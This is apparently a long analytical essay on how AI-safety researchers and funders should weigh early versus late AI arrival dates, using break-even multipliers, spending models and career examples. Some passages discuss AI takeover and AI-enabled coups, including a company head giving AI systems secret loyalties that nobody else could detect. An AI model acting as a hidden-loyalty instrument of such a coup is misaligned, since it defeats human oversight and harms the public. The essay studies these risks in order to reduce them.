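Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, and rounding cannot explain the difference. MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, not 0.043. With these corrections, the future after AI arrives in 2035 is worth 75% more than the future after it arrives in 2045 by Taylor's figures (not 93%), and 62% more by MacAskill's (not 58%). The comparison between 2035 and 2027 does not change.

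Taylor's estimates are about four to five times as high as MacAskill's, mostly because they disagree about how many people have good enough values. MacAskill gives some weight to a demanding standard that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet. This disagreement matters less for choosing a date than it seems to, because the calculation uses only the ratio between the estimates for different dates.

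### The new break-even multiplier

By the published figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much after arrival in 2035 as after arrival in 2027 according to Taylor (0.27/0.21), and 1.54 times as much according to MacAskill (0.068/0.044). The running example has the same eight-year gap and starts only a year later, so it can borrow these ratios. If V is the value of a future without takeover, the break-even multiplier for takeover work becomes

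((1 − p) / p) × V(L) / V(S)

At a 25% chance of early arrival, it rises from 3 to 3.9 with Taylor's ratio and to 4.6 with MacAskill's. Lowering the chance of early arrival to about 21% or 18%, respectively, would have the same effect. Forecasters' estimates of that chance differ by far more than this.

Still, the increase is large enough to change some decisions. Under logarithmic returns, total safety work now has to grow by about 18% or 21% a year, instead of 15%, for work aimed at 2028 to break even. Steady growth of 25% is still well above either threshold and gives an impact multiplier of 6. But if headcount grows by only 10% a year after 2028, the multiplier is 3.7, so a researcher who would have aimed at 2028 should now aim at 2036.

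### Power and preparation

Taylor gives enough numbers to reconstruct the first factor. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all other countries, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10% chance of gaining one, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table.

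For 2035, the chance of American dominance falls to 55%, and the chance of a coup if America dominates falls to 10%. The chance of Chinese dominance rises to 30%. The American part of the risk drops from about 19% to 5.5%, but the Chinese part grows from 5% to 15%, so the later date is only slightly safer overall.

Coup risk is higher in 2027 mainly because AI would be expected to improve very quickly. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that the danger is especially great when one project has much more powerful AI than its competitors. The head of a company could then use AI to give other systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

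Members of the AI Futures Project give estimates from 2% to 20% for the chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator if there is no AI takeover. Taylor's 19% is close to the top of that range, although it also covers coups by other people. If the American risk were 2% in 2027 and proportionally lower in 2035, Taylor's ratio would fall to about 1.13 and the break-even multiplier to 3.4.

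Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress after a later arrival for two reasons. First, AI can probably take over the improvement of software before the design and manufacture of chips, and software improves faster. Second, if each advance in AI is hard to make, full automation will come later and progress after it will be slower. Slower progress would give governments more warning of each problem and more help from AI systems they still controlled.

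A forum commenter argued some years ago that AI could improve faster if it arrived later, because a long wait would let more computing hardware accumulate and make it more likely that the final advance came from a sudden insight. If so, much of the advantage of extra preparation would disappear.

Waiting also means more years in which a pandemic or a war could happen before advanced AI helps prevent it. Both authors think this matters little, and it lowers the second factor by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points between 2027 and 2035.

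The note gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason why the future is worth less after an early arrival, but that factor accounts for less than a fifth of 2035's advantage in either author's figures. Most of the advantage comes from values and reflection. Concentration of power affects those factors too, since a world run by 100 people would pass the note's test for concentration but might contain few people with good values. However, the factors for values and reflection have the least support, and Taylor calls the figures "illegible guesses".

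### The premise about China

Soon after the note appeared, a reader complained that it barely explained why the United States should be expected to lose its lead if AI comes later. The note does briefly give some reasons. China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and a later surge in AI may depend more on expanding industrial production, which China may be able to do faster.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Export controls can limit China's supply because the best chips are made in Taiwan with equipment from America and its allies. If enforcement stays mediocre, China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement could delay its independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. The essay predicts an American win because it places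 the decisive period in 2027 and 2028, but it says China would be in a strong position in the 2030s.

Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In June 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By late November the outlook for China had worsened. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

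A lead of several months could easily disappear over eight years, so it is reasonable to be less sure of American leadership in 2036 than in 2028, even without predicting that China will win. The outcome also depends on policy. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with China close to the frontier, and attributes the difference largely to whether policymakers tighten controls on chips and distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has an interest in those controls.

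If the reader is right, however, the case for aiming at 2028 gets weaker. Chinese leadership lowers the value of the future in 2035, so removing it makes late arrival look better. If China were no more likely to win in 2035 than in 2027, recalculating the first factor from each author's reasoning would raise the break-even multiplier to about 4.3 for Taylor and 4.9 for MacAskill. The premise about China does more to explain why 2045 looks worse than 2035, and without it the two dates might be worth about the same.

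The premise about America may be less secure. Ord pointed out in the interview with Wiblin that nobody knows what state the country will be in by the late 2030s, or whether it will still be an ally of Europe. Taylor's figures assume that American coup risk more than halves by 2035. If that risk stayed at 22%, the break-even multiplier would be about 3.6.

### Reversing the ranking

Taylor and MacAskill warn that they could easily have rated the short-timeline future most valuable if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They initially expected longer timelines to be the most valuable, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but changed their minds partly because they had underestimated the effect of Chinese leadership.

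Their figures support the warning. If values and reflection were equally good in 2027 and 2035, nearly all of the later date's advantage would disappear. Swapping the two dates' figures for those factors would reverse the ranking. The swap would change each of Taylor's guesses by 5 to 8 percentage points and each of MacAskill's by 3.5 to 7, which is well within the error to expect in a guess about the next century.

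| Change to the estimate | Break-even multiplier, Taylor | Break-even multiplier, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| China no likelier to win in 2035 than in 2027 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Values and reflection equally good at both dates | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Figures for values and reflection swapped | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Other futures without takeover worth half as much as a near-best one | 3.2 | 3.1 |

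The last row tests the assumption that only a near-best future counts. Many people would highly value a free and prosperous world even if it fell far short of the best possible one. If every other future without takeover were worth half as much as a near-best one, the value of the future would be 0.61 in 2027 and 0.64 in 2035 by Taylor's figures, a difference of 5%. By MacAskill's figures, the difference would shrink to about 2%. This calculation overvalues futures that end in extinction, but they are too rare to matter much here. People who reject the assumption can therefore keep using a threshold close to 3.

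The two authors' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they developed the model together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments about reflection. They consider their numbers less important than the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future. That seems right, since the general point holds under all of these changes even though the ranking doesn't.

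### Which dates suit which work

The note recommends that people working to prevent takeover focus on AI arriving in 2 to 10 years, which at the time of writing meant roughly 2028 to 2036. Within that range, it recommends the early end for researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once, and the late end for funders. It recommends that people trying to improve futures in which no takeover happens focus on AI arriving in 10 years or more.

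These recommendations consider only leverage, not probability. By the note's test, a researcher has more leverage in 2027 than in 2035 if they could remove at least 29% more risk in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could remove twice as much risk passes easily. In the running example, though, that researcher should aim at 2036, because an impact multiplier of 2 is far below the required 3.9.

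Funders get different advice because money is harder to use quickly. If AI arrives soon, the field will probably be short of skilled people, and funders can't use tens of billions of dollars to train new researchers or build organisations in a year or two. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period to pay for human-level AI researchers, whose numbers can grow much faster than human staff can. Suppose the impact multiplier for direct work is 6, but a funder could spend only half of a large budget usefully before 2028. The multiplier for the whole budget is then 3, below both authors' thresholds. A small donor who can pay the salary of someone ready to start doesn't face this problem.

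For trajectory work, the chance of avoiding takeover replaces the value of the future in the threshold. If that chance is 50% when AI arrives in 2028 and 80% when it arrives in 2036, the break-even multiplier is 3 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 4.8. With the previous section's optimistic figures of 70% and 95%, it is 4.1. With the pessimistic figures of 2% and 30%, it is 45, so trajectory work aimed at a 2028 arrival would rarely be a good use of time.

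It is much less clear whether people could improve the future more in one world than in the other. Researchers have analysed some of the main threats, including AI-enabled coups, in depth only in the last few years, so by 2036 they may have found better ways to prevent them. But safety researchers probably have more influence over AI companies now than they will later. Taylor and MacAskill were unsure which effect is larger, so they relied on the higher chance of avoiding takeover and tentatively recommended late dates.

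That recommendation may not hold if trajectory work becomes crowded. If there is six times as much of it by 2036 as by 2028, and returns are logarithmic, the impact multiplier is 6, which is above the threshold of 4.8. Even people trying to improve the future should then aim at 2028, though the pessimist should still aim at 2036.

The choice of date also depends on which of the two kinds of work one does. With an 80% chance of avoiding takeover and a future worth 0.21 (Taylor's figure for 2027), raising that value by 0.01 does about 4 times as much good as cutting takeover risk by one percentage point. With MacAskill's figure of 0.044, it does about 18 times as much. An increase of 0.01 may be harder to achieve than a one-point cut in risk, especially when the starting value is so low. But people who share MacAskill's view have a stronger reason to do trajectory work, and therefore to consider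 late dates.

Greenblatt, who thinks most people should focus on short timelines, found this the most sympathetic argument against that focus. The argument requires that much of the field's work should go towards improving the future, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. In a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both. Greenblatt also argued that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work. But a higher risk of takeover directly reduces the value of trajectory work, because it lowers the chance that there will be a future to improve.

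## What changes when resources can be saved or invested?

The options so far all use one unit of work today. But a funder can invest money and spend it later, and a researcher can use a year to study or recruit, which may add more than a year of work. Savings help only if AI arrives late enough for someone to spend them, so saving in effect directs resources toward scenarios where AI arrives late.

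### Work that is worth more early

Nearsightedness about future risks is a reason to wait, but Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that three kinds of work should still come early.

The first is course-setting, or working out what the field should do. If a movement is training specialists for one risk when it needs generalists, correcting the mistake sooner saves more effort. The second is self-improvement. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end because there are more years to use it, and the same is true of making an organisation more efficient. The third is growth. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours later.

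Some research also has to start early because it has many steps that must be done in order. Ord was least certain about this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Direct research on a specific risk mostly belongs late in this scheme. Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives the field enough academic standing to attract people. A commenter added that a movement needs something to form around, and that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like to talk about it.

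When Ord wrote his essay, expert surveys put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. He recommended spending about a decade on course-setting, self-improvement and growth before shifting to research on specific risks. In January 2026, after that decade had passed, the EA Forum promoted the essay again and asked whether the field should have put more into growth at the expense of research. One commenter thought so, because the field still had too little talent and influence for problems this big. Whether or not that is right, new recruits who need five years of training would not be ready in time to help if AI arrives in 2028.

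### The Cook–Corlouer model

How fast to spend a stock of money is a question with a more exact answer. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. A reduced version of their model has three equations:

change in capital per year = r × M − x

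change in research per year = x^η

chance of success = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

M is the funder's capital, r is the rate at which it grows, and x is yearly spending. R is the stock of research, and η sets how much research a year's spending buys (it is unrelated to the η of earlier sections). The third equation multiplies the probability p(t) of each possible arrival date by the chance that the research done by then is enough, and adds up the results. R₀ is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and l is the steepness of the S-curve.

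The terms in these equations favour different spending schedules. Cook's estimate of η was 0.3, so doubling one year's spending produces only 23% more research that year. Splitting a sum evenly over two years therefore buys 62% more research than spending it all in one, which favours a steady pace. Interest favours spending later, while the chance that AI arrives before the money is spent favours spending sooner. The S-curve can favour either, because in this version each unit of research adds more to the chance of success as that chance rises to 50%, where a unit adds about six and a half times as much as at 4%.

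The full model also includes influence over AI developers, which the funder buys separately. Cook estimates that influence fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and it gets more expensive as others compete for it. The full model's published formula for the chance of success is 1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)), where S combines research and influence. This is always greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. The formula is missing a reciprocal, which the reduced version includes.

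The optimal spending rates below are the share of capital spent per year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels are defined by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium (10%) | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard (4%) | about 35% | about 8% | 5–6.5% |

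According to the table, a funder who expects AGI around 2030 should spend faster if safety is hard than if it is easy, because there is little time to make the progress needed. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should spend more slowly if safety is hard, so that the capital can grow enough to pay for the work.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that people were spending at most 3% a year. With a median AI arrival date of 2030 and medium safety difficulty, the optimal schedule gave a 39% better result than spending 4% every year. With a median of 2050 and high safety difficulty, the result was less than 2% better because 4% was close to the best rate.

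The highest rates depend on treating the inputs as known. Cook later put probability distributions on nearly all of them and looked for the spending schedule with the best average result. The best constant rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. That run used few samples and allowed some last-minute spending once AGI was clearly close, which makes saving safer. These results still support spending more than 3% a year, but not 35%.

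### When the model favours one date

In Cook and Corlouer's terms, a funder who plans for an arrival date other than the likely one is making a wager. A wager on late arrival means saving even though AGI will probably come soon. They found this worthwhile only occasionally, when success is very unlikely at first but achievable within a few decades, other catastrophes are improbable, and influence is either unimportant or unlikely to get much more expensive. In their example, the median arrival date is 2030 and the initial chance of success is 0.1%. This is the pessimist's position described earlier, except that the money also grows while the funder waits.

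Betting on early arrival means spending fast even though AGI will probably come late. This makes sense if research can't replace influence and influence either fades quickly or will soon cost much more. In that case, a funder whose median estimate for AGI is 2050 should buy influence while it is cheap. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post, argues similarly that in politics a dollar spent in 2026 can achieve things that a dollar spent in 2028 can't. One of its examples was the American midterm elections, which are now over.

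None of these results rely on the neglectedness argument. Cook and Corlouer's model barely includes research funded by other people, which they expected to be its biggest weakness, especially for late arrival. The multiplier of 6 in earlier sections came entirely from such research, so including more of it would probably strengthen the case for spending early.

Most of the inputs are also out of date. They counted $32.3 billion as the effective altruism movement's wealth, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after the post appeared. They assumed $4 billion was available for AI safety, whereas the funders in Manifund's directory expect to give almost half that much in 2026 alone. The Metaculus median for AGI was 2040 then and had moved to late 2030 by the middle of this year. They based the 20% growth rate for capital on the movement's recent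 history, and Cook had spent as little as five minutes on some of the roughly 40 inputs. Anyone who wants a spending rate for 2027 would have to rerun the model.

### Is money any use after AI arrives?

Michael Dickens has built several simpler models, which give different results. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021), donors decide once a decade how much to spend on research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. If AGI turns out friendly, they benefit from whatever money they have left. With a median arrival date of 2050, optimal spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median only a decade away, it is still just 5% a year in the first decade.

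An earlier draft gave no value to leftover money. In that version donors spent far more each decade, and sometimes everything at once.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, went back to assuming that money won't matter once AI has transformed the world. Under this assumption, a donor who knew the date of the transformation would give equal amounts each year until then. Since nobody knows the date, the donor divides the money among the possible dates in proportion to their probability and spreads each part evenly over the years before its date. If the median date is seven years away, the donor gives about 20% of the starting sum in the first year and less later.

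Under this rule, the donor in the running example must spend the 25% of the money assigned to 2028 over two years and the 75% assigned to 2036 over ten. The donor therefore gives away 20% of the starting sum (12.5% plus 7.5%) in each of the next two years, for a total of 40% by the end of 2028, and then 7.5% a year until 2036.

Dickens left out investment returns, and a commenter objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a real return of 5% was a better default, because shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

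### How fast savings would have to grow

Returns can go into the break-even equation from earlier. Suppose that a dollar saved past 2028 grows to G dollars by the time a donor spends it in the long-timeline world, and is useless if AI arrives in 2028. With τ as before, and m(S) and m(L) now measured per dollar of work,

value of spending by 2028 = p × m(S) + (1 − p) × τ × m(L)

value of saving = (1 − p) × G × m(L)

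and spending early is better when the impact multiplier is above

((1 − p) / p) × (G − τ)

If early research keeps its full value, τ is 1 and the threshold in the running example is 3 × (G − 1). With the multiplier of 6, a donor should spend early unless savings would more than triple in eight years, which requires a return of about 15% a year.

That rule applies to a donor too small to affect the size of the field. A single funder who pays for all the work changes the multiplier by spending, and so should spend some of the money early and save the rest. If returns are logarithmic, research lasts, and no one else does any work, the share to spend by 2028 is p × G / (G − 1), or everything if that exceeds 1.

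| Growth of savings over eight years | Break-even multiplier for a small donor | Share a sole funder should spend by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (5% a year) | 1.4 | 77% |
| 1.9-fold (8.5% a year) | 2.8 | 52% |
| 4.3-fold (20% a year) | 9.9 | 33% |
| 10-fold | 27 | 28% |
| 100-fold | 297 | 25% |

The sole funder's share never falls below the probability of early arrival, however high the return. If almost no research had been done by 2028, the first few dollars would add so much to the chance of success that no later return could make up for not spending them.

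Spending on recruitment can raise τ above 1, since an early recruit may bring in others. If τ is greater than G, spending early is better even for someone certain that AI will come late. This is another form of Ord's point about growth, since hiring and training are alternatives to investing in the stock market.

### The 2026 dispute about AI shares

Some donors no longer treat the bottom rows of the table as hypothetical. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), MacAskill argues that philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to grow, plausibly 10-fold to 100-fold. On this view, donors should give most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI. By then they could pay for AI workers, so a shortage of people to hire would no longer limit them. MacAskill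 considers the case much weaker for small donors and worries that giving money away well may require years of real-world practice that AI can't speed up.

A draft of the argument suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) proposed 30% to 50%. The main objection to saving is that other future donors hold the same shares. A billion dollars today might be half of a year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's money grew tenfold, the resulting $10 billion could be 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

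Rapid growth raises the threshold but also raises the multiplier, because the later field is richer. The example assumes that $100 billion a year of new giving is waiting to start, over 50 times what Manifund's directory expects for 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the figure at $40 billion a year, depending on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Assuming yearly giving is a fair stand-in for total work, even a tenfold return justifies saving only if others will be giving less than about $50 billion a year by 2036, or 27 times the 2026 total. Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, found the same pattern in simpler models, where giving later looked better if nobody else was contributing and more outside spending favoured giving now.

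G is also less certain than recent returns suggest. It has to be the return if AI arrives late, and AI shares could do badly in that case. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. After such a fall, shares would have to rise 15-fold to reach three times today's price. Many safety funders would lose money at the same time, so a donor whose savings were in something unrelated to AI would be unusually useful.

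Waiting also gives donors a chance to learn, which the equation leaves out. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose a dollar for a favourite project today is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project next year. The donor may find a better project by then, so $1.40 that can go to any project might be worth just as much. The return needed to justify waiting would then fall from 70% to 40%. Others replied that people in the field learn mostly by trying things, which requires spending money now.

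Coefficient Giving and its main funders are bringing forward donations to global health because they expect much more money from other donors soon, and because charities need time to hire and expand before they can use it (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Both reasons apply at least as well to AI safety, where finding projects may be the harder part. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched by September 2026, is looking for founders to start ambitious safety initiatives on problems that nobody is currently responsible for.

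The disagreement over 5% or 30–50% seems to reflect different expected dates and, according to Carol N, partly different values. With a tenfold return, a sole funder would choose 5% if the chance of early arrival were about 4.5%, and 30% to 50% if it were 27% to 45%. As for values, MacAskill thinks futures without a catastrophe vary enormously in how good they are, so improving those futures matters more than preventing a catastrophe. Improving them is trajectory work, which suits later dates. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter on the reply quotes, sees little use for money after an intelligence explosion, because by then either humanity will have lost or funding will be abundant.

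### What it is worth to know the date

If the best spending rate depends so much on timelines, better forecasts should be valuable. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tested this by comparing a funder whose median forecast was 2027 with one whose median was 2039. A funder nearly certain of the later timeline improved its chance of success by about 40% if it learned that the earlier one was right and adjusted its spending. Correcting the opposite mistake improved the chance by about 20%. These are relative gains, so a 40% improvement would raise a 10% chance to 14%. The pattern also depended on difficulty, and when safety was hard, the largest gains came from correcting mistaken confidence in early arrival.

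Shifting probability between the two forecasts by less than 10 percentage points brought little or no gain, and even moving from 40% to 60% changed little. The sole-funder formula gives a similar result. With 20% returns, a funder who gives early arrival a 25% chance when the right figure is 35% spends 33% of its money by 2028 instead of 46%. The mistake is equivalent to losing about 2.4% of that money.

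A funder can tolerate such errors because it divides its money between dates. A shift of a few points may put a researcher who has to choose one date on the wrong side of the break-even point, but the loss is also small, because the two choices are nearly equal in value near that point.

### Work that changes the arrival date

All these calculations assume that people can forecast the arrival date but not change it. Cook and Corlouer noted that influence might delay AI, for example through policy, and suggested making p(t) depend on influence. They left this out because they expected any delay to be small, particularly if AI was coming soon. They also noted that heavy spending on safety could draw attention to AI and speed up its arrival.

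Delay is easy to add to the two-world example. Moving a little probability from 2028 to 2036 is worth the amount moved times the difference in the chance of success:

value of delay = probability moved × (Q(L) − Q(S))

In the first illustration, the chance of a good outcome was 60% if AI arrived early and 80% if it arrived late. Shifting one percentage point of probability from early to late arrival would be worth 0.2 points. A hundred researcher-years of ordinary safety work aimed at 2028 were worth 0.125 points, so the same people would do better working on delay if they could shift more than about 0.6 of a percentage point. If a good future after late arrival is worth 1.29 times as much as one after early arrival, as in Taylor's figures, shifting one percentage point is worth 0.43 points.

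The optimist and the pessimist from earlier disagreed about which date to aim at, but they nearly agree about the value of delay. The optimist puts the chance of success at 70% if AI arrives early and 95% if it arrives late, so moving one percentage point of probability from early to late arrival raises the overall chance of success by 0.25 points. The pessimist's chances of 2% and 30% make the same shift worth 0.28 points. Someone who thinks success is equally likely at both dates should place no value on delay.

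The formula also quantifies the harm of speeding up AI. Mowshowitz objects that donors who save by investing in AI may accelerate the problem they hope to solve. For most donors this effect is probably tiny, because buying existing shares mainly changes who owns them. Funding a new AI company could matter more.

AI companies can change the arrival date more directly. In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute for safety from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate but also exposes the world to the risks of each capability level for longer. If finishing the takeoff would greatly improve what customers get, taking compute from customers sacrifices less value than delay. Otherwise, taking it from capability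 research sacrifices less.

In Gan's main case, the best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point more than customers' compute does alone. But a regulator in the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, and the whole takeoff is short. An eight-year delay, from 2028 to 2036, would leave time to train people and build institutions, which the model doesn't include.

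## How do the weights change a career choice or a field's division of effort?

People can save effort for later, as they can money. A student gives up two years of work in the hope of doing better work afterwards, which is worthwhile only if AI arrives late enough. In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin uses the example of a master's degree in public policy to show how much the weights can affect one person's decision.

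### A two-year master's degree

In Levin's example, the student would enrol in January 2027 and finish in December 2028. The degree would then raise their impact by 40% a year until the end of 2036, when the rest of their résumé would start to matter more.

With a single median date, starting work now and taking the degree first have equal impact. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, starting now gives seven years of impact, and taking the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also seven. When Levin used a distribution of dates instead, taking the degree first came out slightly ahead.

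Levin then replaced arrival dates with the importance weights Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation and applied the multipliers described earlier (3, 1, 1 and 1/3). These multipliers raise the share of the years before 2029 from 15% to 44%. The table shows the calculations for both versions of the decision, with unscaled totals.

| Period | Work now, importance only | Degree first, importance only | Work now, with multipliers | Degree first, with multipliers |
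|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 28 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | 103 | 76 |

On importance alone, the student loses 15 points by missing the years before 2029 and gains 18 (40% of 45) between 2029 and 2036. With the multipliers, the loss triples to 45 and the gain stays at 18. The degree becomes the worse choice once the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2 (18 / 15). The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't matter, because by then the degree neither helps nor hurts.

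Levin's multipliers were guesses adapted from a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, but they could be far off without changing this decision. The degree would still be the worse choice if the 3 should have been 1.5. The threshold may be a little too low, because some of the 15% probably comes from decisions made before January 2027, which the degree can't affect. If a fifth of it does, the threshold rises to 1.5.

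The running example gives a similar result. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving at the end of 2028 and a 75% chance of arriving at the end of 2036. Starting work now gives an average of 8 years of impact (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10), and the degree gives the equivalent of 8.4 (0.75 × 8 × 1.4). Starting now would come out ahead only if a year of work counted more than 1.8 times as much in the short-timeline world. This is well below the usual threshold of 3 because someone who starts now will still be working in 2036 if AI comes late, so they give up much less than a specialist would.

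A better or shorter course could change the answer. With Levin's multipliers, a two-year degree has to double the student's yearly impact to break even, or raise it by 77% if the benefit lasts beyond 2036. A student who kept up more than 60% of their normal work while studying would also more than break even with the original 40% increase. A three-month course needs to raise impact by only about 7%, assuming importance is spread evenly over 2027 and 2028. Short courses may be enough for many people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview, while promoting a careers book, that people without an AI background can get into policy roles within a couple of months.

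Levin is on leave from a master's degree and will probably not go back, but doesn't think everyone should avoid getting one. A master's is a fairly flexible investment that still helps if nothing decisive happens before 2029. Levin considers research aimed at late AI arrival riskier, because the researcher also has to guess how people will be developing AI by then.

### People who aren't ready yet

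Levin's student could do useful policy work straight away, but many newcomers to technical research can't, according to *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a short post from about 2023. It describes newcomers who come to believe that AI will arrive soon and drop everything to work on projects suited to early arrival, although they may lack the research experience to make much difference.

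The post suggests that readers estimate the probability that AGI arrives in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. It then recommends multiplying each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and working towards the plan with the highest result.

Taken literally, the exercise counts each plan only in the year it was designed for. That can lead to the wrong choice, as in this invented case of a beginner:

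| Plan | Impact if AGI arrives in 2027 (20%) | In 2032 (40%) | In 2042 (40%) | Expected impact, own year only | Expected impact, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start research now | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Train for two years first | 0 | 6 | 7 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Doctorate and academic career | 0 | 1 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The academic career looks best if each plan counts only in its own year, but two years of training is better overall because it helps in both 2032 and 2042. The "~" in the post's title stands for blending the plans, which the post suggests mainly for people who are averse to risk. But this beginner should take the middle plan even if they care only about expected impact.

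Starting now would beat training only if the beginner's impact in 2027 were above 12, not 1. An experienced engineer might be in that position. One commenter thought people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, since a few people had contributed within their first year, though most of them had a background in AI or machine learning. The commenter also thought that being one researcher among 300 was more useful than being one among 1,500. If returns are logarithmic and headcount stands in for total work, the difference is fivefold. The field had reached about 1,100 people by 2025, so someone who began a long doctorate in 2023 will have missed most of that advantage.

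Another commenter put most of their probability on AGI arriving within five years and wanted to use 2024, 2026 and 2028 instead. AGI did not arrive in 2024, and 2026 is almost over. A beginner who gave up on training because of those dates would have had time by now to finish a short programme and start work.

Trainees also have to guess which skills will still be scarce when they finish. In spring 2026, Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI had completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software-engineering (SWE) projects whose results were easy to check. On small safety-research projects, the same setup could do a day to a few weeks' worth of fairly straightforward work. Its biggest weakness there was judging what was worth doing and whether a result was good. Greenblatt thought this judgement was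 improving much more slowly than other abilities. If so, two years spent learning to choose and evaluate research projects should keep more of their value than two years spent learning to write code. The 40% in Levin's example could shrink well before 2036 if the degree teaches things that AI learns in the meantime.

### Projects that take five years or more

Toby Ord's favourite examples offer far more than 40%. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, he says he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because AGI might have been too close. He now meets people who work on those risks because they read it. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ord estimates that its more than 10,000 members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. These are successes he remembers, so they are weak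 evidence about the average book or organisation, but they show how large the benefit can be.

Ord thinks a new book would take about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value. He acknowledges that neglectedness gives current work an additional advantage, which is sometimes larger than the 20% loss.

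Both effects fit into one formula. Suppose that the alternative to the book is a quick project that helps in both worlds, and that its impact is m times as large if AI arrives early. The book has to be better than the quick project, in the long-timeline world, by a factor of

1 + m × p / (1 − p)

With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the factor is 1.25 if the multiplier m is 1, 1.75 if m is 3, and 2.5 if m is 6. In the running example, where the chance is 25% and m is 6, the factor is 3. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. His guess is plausible if, as he says, people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

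In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord grants that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, but says this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. A 50% chance of early arrival and a multiplier of 6 require a factor of 7, so a project with 10 times the impact still meets that threshold. Levin's degree and Ord's book therefore don't conflict, because the same weights can rule out an investment with a modest impact and still favor one with an exceptional impact.

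### A rule for dividing the field

One person's work hardly changes how valuable the next person's work will be, but a whole field's work does, so a field should usually divide its effort.
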